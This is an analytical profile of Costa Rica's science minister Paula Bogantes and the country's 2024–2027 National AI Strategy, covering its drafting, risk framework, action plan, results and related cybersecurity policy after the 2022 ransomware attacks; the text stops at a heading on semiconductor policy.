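# Paula Bogantes and Costa Rica's 2024 National Artificial Intelligence Strategy

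## The minister and the making of the strategy

Paula Bogantes Zamora, a Costa Rican trade and investment specialist, has headed the country's Ministry of Science, Innovation, Technology and Telecommunications (MICITT, its Spanish abbreviation) since February 2023. In October 2024 her ministry launched the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024–2027, or ENIA, the country's first. Such a strategy is a policy document, not a law, in which a government sets out what it wants from AI, what harms it hopes to prevent, and which public bodies should do what by when. Costa Rica's has seven thematic parts, called axes, and a separate action plan with targets.

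The analysis behind the strategy started under Bogantes's predecessor, with help from a development bank, and one of MICITT's directors wrote the text. Under Bogantes, the ministry brought in UNESCO, opened the drafting to outside groups and published the strategy about fourteen months later than planned.

### From trade promotion to the ministry

Bogantes has a background in commerce. She has a business administration degree from the International University of the Americas and a master's in international trade and markets from LEAD University, both in Costa Rica, and a specialisation in organisational leadership from Georgetown University. Before entering government, she managed the digital technology, advanced manufacturing and clean technology sectors at CINDE, the agency that recruits foreign investors for Costa Rica, according to OECD's *Paula Bogantes*, a biography from her time as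 a vice-minister. She had also consulted on competitiveness, innovation and technology policy for clients including the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), according to e-Governance Conference's *Paula Bogantes Zamora*. She then became vice-minister of foreign trade and, per ITU's *Paula Bogantes Zamora*, president of the National Trade Facilitation Council.

Bogantes became minister of MICITT in a reshuffle. On 1 February 2023 her predecessor, Carlos Alvarado Briceño, resigned at the request of President Rodrigo Chaves. The heads of the national water utility and the rural development institute also resigned that day at his request, according to OPNA's list of cabinet changes, *Cambios en Gabinete*. Chaves announced at a press conference that Bogantes would replace Alvarado, and Convergencia Latina credited her with experience in digital transformation, blockchain and cybersecurity.

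Bogantes took the oath as minister on 6 February 2023, according to the ministry's bulletin, MICITT (2023), and The Tico Times' *Science & Tech Minister Paula Bogantes Zamora's Vision for Costa Rica's Space Agency* (2023). The official gazette published her appointment on 13 February as Agreement 194-P, which is listed in a gazette summary from the attorney general's office, PGR (2023). The post also made her chair of the board of the Costa Rican Space Agency.

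President Laura Fernández kept Bogantes on when she succeeded Chaves in May 2026. By 30 October nine senior officials had left, three of them ministers, according to La Nación's *Octubre sacude el gabinete de Laura Fernández*. Fernández dismissed two of the three ministers, Manuel Tovar and Indiana Trejos, who under Chaves had run the foreign trade ministry where Bogantes once worked. Bogantes was still in office in early November, when La Nación's *Viceministro contradice a ministra de Ciencia y Tecnología* reported that one of her vice-ministers had publicly contradicted her about a credit database that a hacker said he had stolen.

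### What MICITT can and cannot do

A Costa Rican ministry that holds the *rectoría* of a field sets policy for it, while other institutions, many of them autonomous, carry out much of the work. MICITT has this role for science, innovation, digital transformation and telecommunications. It deals most directly with companies in telecommunications. In August 2026, for instance, Bogantes defended a new sliding fee on broadcast frequencies, with a top rate of 7.73%, against the television company Teletica. She argued that fewer than 20% of television stations would pay the top rate, according to La Nación's *Paula Bogantes responde a Teletica por nuevo canon*.

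The ministry depends far more on others for its work on AI. MICITT's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024), the consultation draft of March 2024, lists who does what. MICITT defines the scope of AI projects, while the education ministry is responsible for school curricula, a small agency called PRODHAB for personal data, and the Legislative Assembly for legislation. Of the draft's 35 planned results, MICITT alone is responsible for ten and shares 22 with other bodies. The remaining three, all to do with training, belong entirely to universities, the national training institute and others. All seven results on using AI inside government need at least one partner institution.

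Data protection is an example of the problem. MICITT wrote in the draft that the existing law lacks the sanctions needed to deal with misuse of personal data. It also found ambiguities, omissions and contradictions in the bill meant to replace that law. A ministry can publish guides and technical standards, but it can't create penalties. Yet the draft makes MICITT solely responsible for an "ethical and normative framework" protecting individual rights by 2025, and lists the Assembly only as an institution that may lend its support. If the framework was to bind private companies, the ministry couldn't meet that deadline without the Assembly.

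The other limit is money. Among the country's weaknesses, MICITT listed low spending on research and budget constraints in the bodies that set policy. Murillo (2026) reported in *Informáticos* that in September 2026, two years after the launch, the technology industry chamber Camtic called for a stronger MICITT with a budget and a real capacity to coordinate other institutions. Camtic is hardly hostile to MICITT, which thanks it among other organisations in the published strategy.

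### The drafting, 2022 to 2024

The ministry laid the groundwork for the strategy in the second half of 2022, before Bogantes arrived. With the IDB's help, it studied the country's strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats in AI, then checked the results in two workshops with people from the public and private sectors. Drawing on this and other studies, MICITT later reported that Costa Rica had stable institutions, a universal health service with digital patient records, and a strong business in exporting software and services. But the country spent only 0.37% of GDP on research and development, compared with the 2.5% identified as optimal in an IDB study. It had no dedicated university degree in AI, so students had to enter the field through computing courses. Of 267 public institutions that the comptroller general assessed in 2022, thirteen had reached a high level of digital maturity.

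Formal drafting began on 27 February 2023, three weeks after Bogantes took office, according to MICITT's bulletin. The public event "Towards an artificial intelligence strategy in Costa Rica", at which MICITT signed a letter of commitment with UNESCO, was probably held the same day. The two agreed to develop a national AI policy, hold workshops and identify AI projects, The Tico Times reported in *In Central America, Costa Rica will be the first country to implement*. The work was to be based on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding text from 2021. Bogantes told the audience that AI "has enormous potential, but at the same time, it poses great challenges", and said she wanted Costa Rica to join the network of countries that were first to adopt the Recommendation.

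The plan was to present the strategy in August 2023, which was ambitious for a process that had only just begun, and it didn't happen. The draft's bibliography includes web pages that MICITT's staff consulted on 13 August 2023 and a UNESCO article from late September, so they were still collecting material when the strategy was due. In the draft, MICITT gave no reason for the delay.

Three international organisations supported the work from the start, and their contributions were of different kinds:

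- UNESCO provided the ethical framework and the formal partnership. Most of the draft's six guiding principles, such as human dignity and human oversight, refer explicitly to its Recommendation.
- The IDB did most of the outside analysis that the draft mentions. Besides the 2022 study, it paid for or carried out consultancies and helped MICITT review other countries' strategies and Costa Rica's existing laws. Its fAIr LAC initiative, which promotes responsible AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, attended the 2023 event and appears separately in the final acknowledgements, but its own share is hard to tell apart from the bank's.
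- CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, backed the project at the launch event. Its most visible trace in the draft is a 2021 report on data and AI in the public sector, which MICITT used for its account of both the risks and the possible uses in government.

### The consultation

MICITT consulted in stages. A committee of AI experts reviewed the text. Then, between the last week of January and the first week of February 2024, about a hundred people from government, business, universities, civil society and international organisations discussed it in workshops. The workshop group was small for a national policy, though fairly varied. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, and the Inter-American Institute for Cooperation on Agriculture supported the sessions. The version of 12 March 2024 was the draft for an open public consultation, which was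 to follow with further changes to the text.

The participants were quite critical, judging from MICITT's own summary. They said that the region lacked the capacity to host AI models and mostly consumed other people's technology. They wanted PRODHAB to have stronger technical skills, pointed to unequal internet access, and complained that some institutions had no open data. In the session on government, people raised fears of losing jobs to AI and asked for retraining, and for mental health support during the transition. They also wanted the planned actions to be clear, realistic, and adequately funded, and oversight bodies to take part so that someone could evaluate the strategy objectively.

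Little of this was in the March draft's commitments. The axis on data security and privacy contains a single planned result, a tool for managing risks to data quality, which is a different problem from privacy. MICITT would write the annual progress report itself, and the draft has no outside evaluator for the review every two years.

The draft was also visibly unfinished. MICITT wrote that each strategic objective came from a national priority, but the objective of improving public services has no priority attached to it, and the priority of cutting the fiscal deficit oddly leads to an objective about skills. The ministry cites a Microsoft study in one place as projecting that AI could raise annual growth from 3.5% to as much as 7.8%, and elsewhere cites it for a 7.8% rise in GDP, which is a much smaller claim. A sentence about "our results" on workers in the United States reads like a translation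 from one of the papers cited beside it. Consultation is meant to catch such errors, but they suggest that the ministry was short of editing time even seven months after the original deadline.

### What changed before publication

MICITT published the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial 2024-2027* (2024) in a simplified edition for general readers and put the full version on its website. The simplified edition's cover is marked "version 2.6" and dated 23 August 2024, but its credits page is dated 24 October 2024, the same month as the launch. Bogantes and her vice-minister for science, Orlando Vega Quesada, are credited with general direction. Marlon Ávalos Elizondo, the ministry's director of research, development and innovation, wrote the text and laid it out.

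The acknowledgements give some idea of who influenced the ministry. Apart from MICITT's own departments, they have 19 entries. A large share are international bodies, and several are business and professional associations. The public universities appear through their joint council of rectors. The only Costa Rican advocacy group is Fundación Paniamor, which works on children's rights. No trade unions are listed, although jobs had been one of the main worries in the workshops.

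Between March and October the ministry made at least three substantive changes, including a new definition of AI. The draft had used one from a regional network of digital government agencies, which described AI as technologies that let machines imitate human intelligence. MICITT replaced it with the definition of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that Costa Rica joined in 2021. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content or decisions. I don't think either definition is precise, but the OECD's is easier to work with because a regulator can more easily examine how a system produces its outputs than whether it imitates intelligence.

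The second change was a new chapter on managing risk, with reference standards, risks specific to Costa Rica and a procedure for handling incidents. The March draft had only listed five risks under one of the priorities and included some discussion of threats such as job losses and cyberattacks. MICITT also proposed to strengthen its own cybersecurity directorate and the national digital government agency so that they could detect and contain threats. It is surprising that the March draft had no such chapter, since the ministry was itself a victim of the 2022 ransomware attacks.

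Third, the ministry's international ambitions grew. The March draft's main international commitment was to work with foreign organisations and learn from successful policies elsewhere. By October MICITT wanted Costa Rica to be a leader in the global governance of AI, through the OECD, the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence and the group of countries supporting the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative on advanced AI. In her foreword Bogantes wrote of making the country a regional leader in adopting and creating advanced technology. Adopting it looks more realistic than creating it, given the weaknesses the ministry had documented a few months earlier.

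### Was it the first in Central America?

The claim dates from the 2023 event, when it was still a forecast. The Tico Times reported that a strategy presented in August 2023 would make Costa Rica the first country in Central America to build an AI policy. The headline described Costa Rica as the first to "implement" one, although the ministry had only agreed to write it by then.

Even with the delay, the claim is probably true of the seven countries of the Central American isthmus, but not of a wider region that includes the Dominican Republic, a Caribbean member of the Central American Integration System. The Dominican Republic launched its national AI strategy in October 2023, two months after Costa Rica's original deadline and a year before Costa Rica's launch.

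## What the strategy says and how far it has been carried out

The strategy's general objective is to promote the ethical, safe and responsible use, adoption and development of AI, so that citizens benefit and nobody comes to harm. MICITT set out principles, a risk classification for AI systems and seven axes of work, and left the detailed commitments to the action plan. The strategy covers values fairly completely but has little on enforcement or funding. By April 2026, eighteen months after the launch, the ministry reported several thousand people trained and a growing network of community labs. Its main regulatory project, a sandbox for testing AI products under supervision, was still unfinished.

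### The definition and the principles

The OECD definition that MICITT adopted is broad enough to cover both spam filters and hospital diagnostic software. MICITT also adopted the OECD's account of a system's life cycle, which runs from design, data collection and model building through verification and deployment to monitoring. Several of the principles apply to the whole cycle, so developers have responsibilities before anyone uses the product.

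There are seven guiding principles, one more than in the consultation draft:

- Peace and human dignity: MICITT discourages the development and use of AI for military purposes, in line with the country's pacifist identity.
- Human oversight: people keep ultimate control and never fully delegate life-or-death decisions. A doctor, for instance, must approve an AI-assisted diagnosis before the patient hears it.
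- Transparency and explainability: people can find out how a system reached a decision about them, and challenge it.
- Equity and non-discrimination: developers and users of AI test continually for bias.
- Accountability: a person or legal entity answers for what a system does.
- Sustainability and well-being: this includes energy use and effects on animals and ecosystems.
- Security, cybersecurity and information protection.

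Five more principles cut across all of these: gender, accessibility, data protection (with privacy and intellectual property), research, and education.

The strategy's most ambitious principle is transparency, under which MICITT wrote that people always have the right to know when they are interacting with AI and may decide that it should not affect them. A general right to opt out is a large promise from a government that wants to automate its own services, and the action plan has no task to create this right. The closest measure is the housing institute's plan for a chatbot that can transfer users to a human.

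### The seven axes

MICITT's action plan for the strategy, *Plan de Acción Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial Costa Rica 2024-2027* (2025), dates from March 2025, and MICITT issued a longer version that August. The examples below come from the August version.

| Axis | Examples of tasks and targets | Responsible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Ethical, safe and responsible AI | Evaluate 20 institutions against ethical and technical standards by 2027 | MICITT |
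| 2. Territorial coordination and economic development | Train 90 local governments in AI; give 7,000 families tools for tracing cattle | Municipal and rural development institutes |
| 3. Research, development and innovation | Publish a national AI research agenda in 2025; fund nine applied research projects by 2027 | MICITT; the state innovation agency |
| 4. Smart government | Publish a catalogue of public-sector AI projects in 2026; launch a labour ministry chatbot in 2025 | MICITT; labour ministry |
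| 5. Training and talent | Design 20 AI training programmes by 2027; keep women at 40% of enrolment | National training institute |
| 6. Digital infrastructure | Have three operators offering 5G in 2025; study the feasibility of national computing capacity in 2027 | MICITT |
| 7. International leadership | Join international working groups; promote AI provisions in trade agreements (no targets set) | MICITT |

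Smart government takes up about a third of the August plan. Most of this is routine work such as staff training, chatbots and data analysis, but a few tasks are more sensitive. The public security ministry wants more AI in units that include the drug police and the border police, with a target of eight systems for 2027. The state electricity company, ICE, has a provisional task to predict homicides over the short term, with profiles of each canton (the local unit of government). In another provisional task, the water utility planned to use AI in recruitment in 2025.

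MICITT's strategy identifies hiring and law enforcement as areas where AI can discriminate. But the action plan has no column for a task's risk level, so a reader can't tell whether anyone has assessed AI systems in these areas.

MICITT has since begun developing its own AI assistant to guide people step by step through priority public procedures, according to *Micitt desarrolla un asistente con IA que le guiaría en trámites públicos* (Umaña Rojas, 2026). The ministry plans to offer it from 2027, the last year of the strategy.

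### What "safe" means in the first axis

The Spanish name of the first axis includes the word *segura*, which means both "safe" and "secure". The ministry's English edition uses "secure", which fits much of the content better. Under the security principle, a system should work reliably in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in adverse conditions. It should withstand cyberattacks and recover quickly from them. People should also be able to intervene in, repair or switch off a system that behaves harmfully. In the milder description of the axis itself, MICITT encourages developers to look for biases and ethical dilemmas from the programming stage onwards.

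The strategy has a list of fifteen risks. Seven of them are about how AI systems treat and influence people:

- bias and discrimination
- loss of privacy
- manipulation of behaviour
- false content such as deepfakes
- decisions without human intervention
- algorithms' influence on political and social decisions
- misreading of social or cultural context

Four of the eight risks in the strategy are mainly economic or social: job losses, loss of skills through dependence on machines, unequal access, and weaker human creativity. The other four are cyberattacks, military use and mass surveillance, the climate impact of training models, and the difficulty of keeping systems up to date. MICITT didn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity. It presented them as the key risks for Costa Rica, but relied almost entirely on international research and cited no incidents in Costa Rica.

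To decide how strictly to treat a system, MICITT adapted the four risk levels of the European Union's AI Act:

- Unacceptable risk means prohibition. The examples are unauthorised weapons, mass facial recognition for surveillance, and social scoring.
- High risk covers sensitive fields such as health, education and justice. These systems need a detailed impact assessment before use, mandatory human oversight and third-party audits.
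- Medium risk includes recommendation systems and AI tools for public administration, which need transparency and periodic review by ethical and technical committees.
- Low risk covers things like spam filters and video games, for which basic security standards are enough.

An assessment should look at fundamental rights, bias, cybersecurity, explainability and environmental impact.

This scheme sorts systems by their use, which leaves a gap for general-purpose models. MICITT mentions GPT-4o in its introduction, but a model like that has no single use and so no level of its own. MICITT didn't adopt the EU AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which include extra duties for the most capable ones. The strategy has no tests for dangerous capabilities, sets no threshold at which a model would need special treatment, and doesn't discuss AI that escapes human control. The closest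 provisions are the off switch, the limit on delegating life-or-death decisions, and a plan to prepare MICITT's incident response centre for "failures in autonomous decision-making". These would help with a faulty system in a Costa Rican hospital or ministry, but would do little about a highly capable model that a foreign company develops and runs on its own servers.

Three government bodies share supervision. MICITT's directorate of research, development and innovation governs the overall strategy, and its cybersecurity directorate responds to incidents. The National Agency for Digital Government leads AI projects in the public sector and manages their risks, so it has to both promote and police them. MICITT wrote that independent ethics committees could be an effective check, but the action plan doesn't include a task to set one up.

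### Legal force and money

The strategy doesn't bind companies, even where MICITT wrote that Costa Rica should prohibit systems of unacceptable risk. The Assembly would have to pass any ban, and it has been discussing Bill 23.771, which would regulate AI. Companies must still obey existing laws, including Law 8968 on personal data.

MICITT intended to apply the risk framework partly through its National Digital Technologies Code, which rests on an executive decree and so could give the framework legal force for public bodies. How many institutions this would reach depends on the code's scope. Otherwise, the only commitments are those that institutions accepted in the action plan, where MICITT set no penalty for missing a target.

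The strategy has no overall budget or stated total cost, and the action plan has no column for money. MICITT called dedicated budgets for AI research critical but didn't propose an amount. It also promised to evaluate how well institutions had executed "the plan's budget", although the plan doesn't contain one. In practice, each institution seems to need its own funds or a foreign donor.

### How an aim becomes a task

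The action plan is a long table. Each row starts from a line of action in the strategy and narrows it down until someone can check whether it happened. Line 1.1 is to propose an ethical and legal framework for the responsible use, adoption and development of AI in Costa Rica. It has three expected results, of which the first is a working regulatory sandbox. MICITT broke that one down as follows:

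1. Objective: design the management model for the sandbox.
2. Indicator: a finished management model.
3. Baseline: zero, since none existed.
4. Target: finish the model in 2025.
5. Responsible body: MICITT's directorate of research, development and innovation.

The target is clear and easy to check, but it falls well short of the expected result, which is a sandbox in operation. The target is only a document describing how to run one, so MICITT could meet it in full without any company testing a product.

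The strategy's second intended result is a "comprehensive and inclusive" framework that doesn't limit innovation. The most specific task under it is a framework for diagnostic software in health care, which the health ministry was to make official in 2025. MICITT also set itself a target of six AI policies, three in 2026 and three in 2027, but didn't name their subjects.

The third result is a system for checking that developers and users of AI comply with ethical and technical standards. It is the closest thing in the plan to real oversight, but it comes late. MICITT is to design the system and evaluate the first ten institutions in 2026, which leaves little room for delay, and evaluate ten more in 2027.

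### What moved between March and August 2025

In March, line 1.1 had five targets, which belonged to MICITT and the health ministry. By August it had twelve, with seven more institutions taking part, including the planning ministry, the state insurer and the child welfare agency. MICITT's own targets didn't change. Most of the seven promised to write an AI policy for their own staff. Three of them, including ICE, were listed as still formalising their commitment.

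The plan grew from 31 pages to 51, and several tasks that had no confirmed owner in March had one in August. The rural development institute, for example, took on the cattle-tracing project. The education ministry also became a full participant and set targets to train 45% of teachers in 2026 and another 45% in 2027.

Not all of the changes were improvements. In March, MICITT had a target of 370 graduates from a technical secondary course in AI by 2027. In August, it replaced that target with counts of technical courses with AI content and student fair projects made with AI. Those are easier to achieve and are weaker evidence that anyone has learned a skill. In both versions, all the targets for international leadership were "to be defined", as was the target for a National Centre of Excellence in AI, one of the strategy's most prominent promises.

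The plan also contains apparent errors. Both versions give a baseline of 323,200 AI training sessions in community labs but a target of 6,000. In August the finance ministry committed to attending 90 activities a year on drafting the ethical framework, where 90 may be a mistake for 90%. Several of the social security fund's tasks appear twice. Such errors matter more here than they would in the strategy itself, because MICITT must measure progress against the plan.

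### What MICITT says it delivered

The ministry's fullest account is MICITT's *Informe Final de Gestión de la Dirección de Investigación, Desarrollo e Innovación* (2026). Marlon Ávalos, the director who wrote the strategy, addressed it to Bogantes on 30 April 2026, a week before he left his post. It is the handover report that the comptroller's rules require, so he was largely reporting on his own work. His main figures were:

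- more than 5,000 people trained in AI
- 26 community innovation labs, where people can use equipment such as 3D printers and learn digital skills, with over 7,500 people trained and more than ₡750 million of direct investment
- more than a hundred actions under way in public institutions
- over 40 public, private and academic participants in the workshop that began work on the regulatory sandbox

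The labs are probably the most tangible result, although much of their work isn't about AI. Ávalos gave three different starting numbers for them (four, five and seven), but even from seven, the network at least tripled.

The training figure seems to include about 2,000 officials in an Inter-American Development Bank programme for all of Latin America and the Caribbean, so a good part of the total may not be Costa Rican. Another 1,500 or more took an online course from UNESCO and Oxford's business school. In a joint presentation, Salazar, the UN's coordinator in Costa Rica, and Bogantes, the minister, said that over 1,000 people had enrolled in that course. The two numbers may come from different dates, but enrolment does not show how many people finished the course.

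These results are hard to compare with the action plan because Ávalos didn't go through its targets one by one. Where a comparison is possible, the results are mixed. MICITT had aimed to bring specialised technology to 100 farm businesses in 2025, and Agroboost, which appears to be the programme for this target, reached 87.

The sandbox is further behind. Its management model was due in 2025, but in April 2026 Ávalos described the project as still in progress and urged his successor to make it operational. He wrote in one place that MICITT had designed the sandbox and in another that it had started to design it. The health ministry's framework for diagnostic software, also due in 2025, doesn't appear in his account of AI results.

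He said the directorate managed over ₡2.4 billion (roughly US$5 million) and another US$5.6 million in international cooperation. These sums covered all its programmes, from bioeconomy to the labs, and were not a budget for the strategy.

### What the outside assessments found

Ávalos also credited the strategy with Costa Rica's fifth place in the Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA). *Costa Rica mantiene quinto lugar en índice regional de IA* (Murillo, 2026) reports that the country kept that place in the 2026 edition, with 56.0 points, and ranked first in Central America. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay made up the leading group, called "pioneers".

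CENIA, Chile's national AI centre, and CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for the region, created the index. CEPAL published the method in *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial (ILIA) 2025* by Soto, Durán and colleagues (2026). The index has three dimensions: the conditions for AI (infrastructure, data and talent), its development (research, innovation and adoption), and governance (national vision and institutions, international engagement and regulation).

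That third dimension helps explain Costa Rica's rise. In 2024 the country ranked ninth with 43.63 points, and the index's country sheet, *Ficha Costa Rica* (2024), noted that it still had no national strategy. The sheet also recorded a 25-point fall for international engagement, because Costa Rica wasn't taking part in setting standards. MICITT deserves credit for publishing a strategy, but doing so would have raised the governance score whether or not anyone carried it out, so the ranking is only weak evidence of implementation.

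The AILA, the UN Development Programme's assessment of AI readiness, is more useful on that question. UNDP had already used the method in Colombia (UNDP, 2024). In Costa Rica, the assessment combined technical analysis, surveys and workshops to cover the wider AI ecosystem, the government's own use of AI, and the ethical and regulatory framework. MICITT and UNDP led it jointly, so it wasn't fully independent of the ministry.

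The findings came out in September 2026. UNDP placed Costa Rica at a "systematic" stage of preparation, meaning that it has structured initiatives and a real institutional base but can't yet deploy AI securely and at scale, as Murillo (2026), in *Evaluación de IA*, reported. The strengths included the strategy itself, fairly good digital foundations and some open data. The weaknesses were more specific:

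- Data governance is fragmented, with poor quality, few common standards and systems that can't exchange information.
- Connectivity is worse outside the capital region.
- Public institutions lack hardware and coordinate badly, and red tape slows their projects.
- Rules on the use and supervision of AI are weak, as are data protection and cybersecurity.

UNDP concluded that the most visible gap was in implementation, not vision, and that Costa Rica didn't need a new vision. The same study found a shortage of specialised AI talent, according to El Financiero's *La brecha del talento digital*. Murillo (2026), in *Expertos cuestionan resultados de evaluación de Inteligencia Artificial*, reported three days later that two experts disputed the study's results.

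MICITT and UNDP agree that the strategy gave Costa Rica a direction and that the country is ahead of many of its neighbours. But the ministry mostly counted people trained, labs opened and actions started, while UNDP asked whether institutions had the data, equipment and rules to run AI systems well. Both accounts can be true, but UNDP's question is closer to the strategy's purpose.

Ávalos, MICITT's departing director, gave his successors advice close to UNDP's diagnosis. He called for a coordinating body with binding powers, a law on regulatory sandboxes and more national computing capacity. He also wanted research spending to rise from 0.29% of GDP to between 0.8% and 1.0% by 2032. The ministry had reported a higher figure, 0.37%, when it was drafting the strategy.

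Some of the gaps UNDP found match tasks that weren't due until late in the plan. MICITT scheduled its guide to data governance for 2026 and expected only ten institutions to have published their own manuals by the end of 2027. The 2027 target for computing capacity is a preliminary feasibility study, so even if MICITT meets it, the hardware will have to come under the next strategy.

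## Cybersecurity and semiconductors

When Bogantes took over MICITT in February 2023, Costa Rica was still under a state of emergency because of ransomware attacks. Criminals had hacked the finance ministry in April 2022 and the public health system in May. Bogantes had no part in the first response, but she took over the recovery, and the United States paid for much of it. She has had less to do with semiconductor policy, which the foreign trade ministry wrote. Intel, the most important company involved, has since moved its Costa Rican chip assembly to Asia.

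### The 2022 attacks

Conti, a Russian ransomware group, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry on 18 April 2022 and also got into the labour ministry, the meteorological institute and MICITT, according to Dark Reading's *Costa Rica Declares State of Emergency Under Sustained Conti Cyberattacks*. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. Conti also copied files and threatened to publish them. For a time the government couldn't collect taxes digitally, process import duties or track its own revenue and spending. Despite the disruption, *Government of Costa Rica FAQ on the sovereign credit implications* still projected a deficit close to its earlier forecast of 4.8% of GDP.

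Conti reportedly demanded US$10 million. The outgoing president, Carlos Alvarado Quesada (not the Carlos Alvarado who preceded Bogantes as minister), refused to pay and said the attackers wanted to threaten the country's stability during the handover of power, according to The Record's *Costa Rica's new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack*. The group then published the stolen data, reportedly 97% of 672 gigabytes, according to IAPP's *Ransomware attacks lead to national emergency in Costa Rica*. Diálogo Américas' *Costa Rica under Cyberattack by Russian Conti Gang* reports that Conti raised its demand on 16 May. A later article, QCostarica's *Costa Rica did not pay hackers, rather millions to restore data*, reports that the demand fell from US$20 million to US$10 million, but the reports from the time are probably more reliable.

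Rodrigo Chaves declared a national emergency on his first day as president, in May. The same month, a second group, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which runs the public hospitals, and demanded US$5 million in bitcoin. Bogantes confirmed in 2023 that the fund had never recovered some patient records, including records from cancer care.

Costa Rica's repairs long outlasted both gangs. Conti fell apart within months and the FBI disrupted Hive in January 2023, according to press reports listed in *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre.

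There are several measures of the cost, and they don't add up to a total:

- The emergency plan put the cost of the response at ₡15.9 billion, or roughly US$25 million. Institutions were to pay 70% of it from their own funds and the National Emergency Fund the rest.
- The comptroller general found that the attacks had affected the work of at least 45,535 public servants and 49 types of procedures and services.
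- QCostarica reported that the government had spent US$25 million on partly recovering its data. This may be the same money as in the emergency plan, or a confusion with a US grant of the same size.

None of these covers what businesses lost while customs and tax systems were down. QCostarica also asked whether paying the ransom would have been cheaper, since the lowest demands came to US$15 million. One security specialist it quoted put the chance of getting a decryption key at 70% at best. The comparison makes paying look better than it was, because even with a key, the government would have had to secure the systems the attackers had entered.

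### The national cybersecurity strategy

The government's longer-term response was MICITT's *Costa Rican National Cybersecurity Strategy 2023-2027* (2023), which Bogantes introduced in November 2023, almost a year before the AI strategy. The Organization of American States provided technical support. MICITT acknowledged that Costa Rica had dropped from 42nd to 77th between 2020 and 2023 in the National Cyber Security Index, which an Estonian academy compiles.

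The strategy has five pillars: governance, law, protection of infrastructure, skills, and cooperation. Its most important practical measures are MICITT's plans to strengthen CSIRT-CR, the existing centre that coordinates the government's response to incidents, and to add SOC-CR, a permanent national security operations centre that would monitor for threats as well as respond to them. Until SOC-CR was running, a temporary monitoring service would cover the institutions that MICITT considered most important.

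| Measure | Target | Source of money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National coordination team | From 4 people to 21 in 2024 | Institutions' own funds |
| Monitoring service for priority institutions | Complete in 2024 | International cooperation |
| Permanent operations centre (SOC-CR) | 30% complete in 2024, the rest in 2025 | International cooperation |
| Risk assessments of critical infrastructure | 80% by 2027 | International cooperation |
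| National registry of incidents | All public institutions reporting by 2027 | International cooperation |
| System for notifying people affected by an incident | All public institutions using it by 2027 | Institutions' own funds |

The cybersecurity plan is better than the AI strategy's in one respect, because every action has an entry for funding, though MICITT gave only the type of source and no amounts. All eleven actions on monitoring, incident response and critical infrastructure depend on international cooperation, so the core of the country's defence would be at risk if donors lost interest. MICITT also set a weak target for domestic budgets. It wanted 80% of public institutions to be "aware of the importance" of budgeting for cybersecurity, which doesn't require them to spend anything.

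The United States is the main donor. Chaves announced a US$25 million project with American funding for equipment, software and training, and Bogantes said the money would go into a security operations centre, according to Centroamérica360's *EEUU financiará proyecto de $25 millones para ciberseguridad de Costa Rica*.

### Results and later incidents

According to MICITT, much of this happened. Its *Memoria 2025-2026* reports that the ministry's cybersecurity directorate became a permanent operation in 2025 with 21 people, matching the 2024 target for the coordination team. This helped the government lift the state of emergency. US aid supplied ministries and essential services with security tools, and other foreign help paid for a forensic laboratory that MICITT shares with the judicial police and the intelligence directorate. More than 11,000 people received training in online safety. The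 report's cybersecurity chapter doesn't mention by name the permanent operations centre that was due in 2025.

MICITT also cited a 2025 report by the Inter-American Development Bank and the Organization of American States (OAS) that ranked Costa Rica among the five most mature countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. The ministry took this to mean more stable services with fewer interruptions. That goes too far, since a maturity ranking mostly measures whether a country has the right institutions and rules. The OAS had also helped to write the strategy.

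In May 2023, a year after Hive's attack and before the strategy, the comptroller general's auditors found no cybersecurity risk management at the health ministry, which is separate from the social security fund. The finding appears in a draft of the Contraloría General de la República's *Informe de auditoría de carácter especial sobre la seguridad de la información* (2023).

More recent numbers are hard to interpret. Pacheco (2026), in *Micitt*, reported at the end of November that incidents at public institutions had risen from 15 to 35 in a year. That is a disappointing total for the third year of a strategy, but part of the rise could come from better detection or from more institutions reporting incidents, as MICITT intended.

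Counts of attempted attacks are even less useful, because they are a poor guide to how many attackers got in. MICITT has counted over 75,000 attempts so far in 2026 against the bodies it monitors, while La República's *Costa Rica recibió 313 millones de intentos de ciberataques* (2026) gives 313 million for the whole country in six months. The security company Fortinet counted over 770 million in the first half of 2023. If the last two figures are comparable, attempts fell by more than half.

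The dispute over the allegedly stolen credit database has been the most awkward case for Bogantes. MICITT was already investigating, according to El Financiero's *Nueva amenaza cibernética en Costa Rica*, when Bogantes said that the database had been bought. *Micitt se niega a revelar cómo obtuvo base de datos de ticos* (León, 2026) reported on 2 October that the ministry had then refused to say who negotiated with the attacker. Her vice-minister, Alonso Zeledón, later denied any purchase, according to La Nación. If someone did pay, that would be hard to reconcile with the refusal to pay Conti in 2022, because buying stolen data also rewards the thief. Whether or not anyone paid, the contradiction is a problem because people whose data may be for sale need one reliable account from the ministry.

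### Security rules for 5G

In 2023, under Bogantes, MICITT and the public security ministry issued Executive Decree 44196, which set cybersecurity rules for 5G networks. The disputed part treats equipment as high-risk if the supplier's home country hasn't joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. China hasn't, so the rule in effect excluded Huawei, which challenged it in court. The government defended the decree on national security grounds. Convention membership is a rough test because it shows whether a country has agreed to cooperate on cybercrime but doesn't assess the equipment itself.

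The rules also brought Costa Rica closer to the United States. In April 2024 the two countries signed an agreement on the digital economy that emphasises open, secure networks, according to The Tico Times' *Costa Rica Tackles Digital Divide with AI and 5G Plans*. In the January 2025 spectrum auction, the winning companies paid about US$34 million, 10% of the spectrum's value, and agreed to cover the rest by installing 3,351 base stations, mostly in areas with poor coverage. MICITT reports that 5G is now available in some form in all seven provinces.

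### Who runs semiconductor policy

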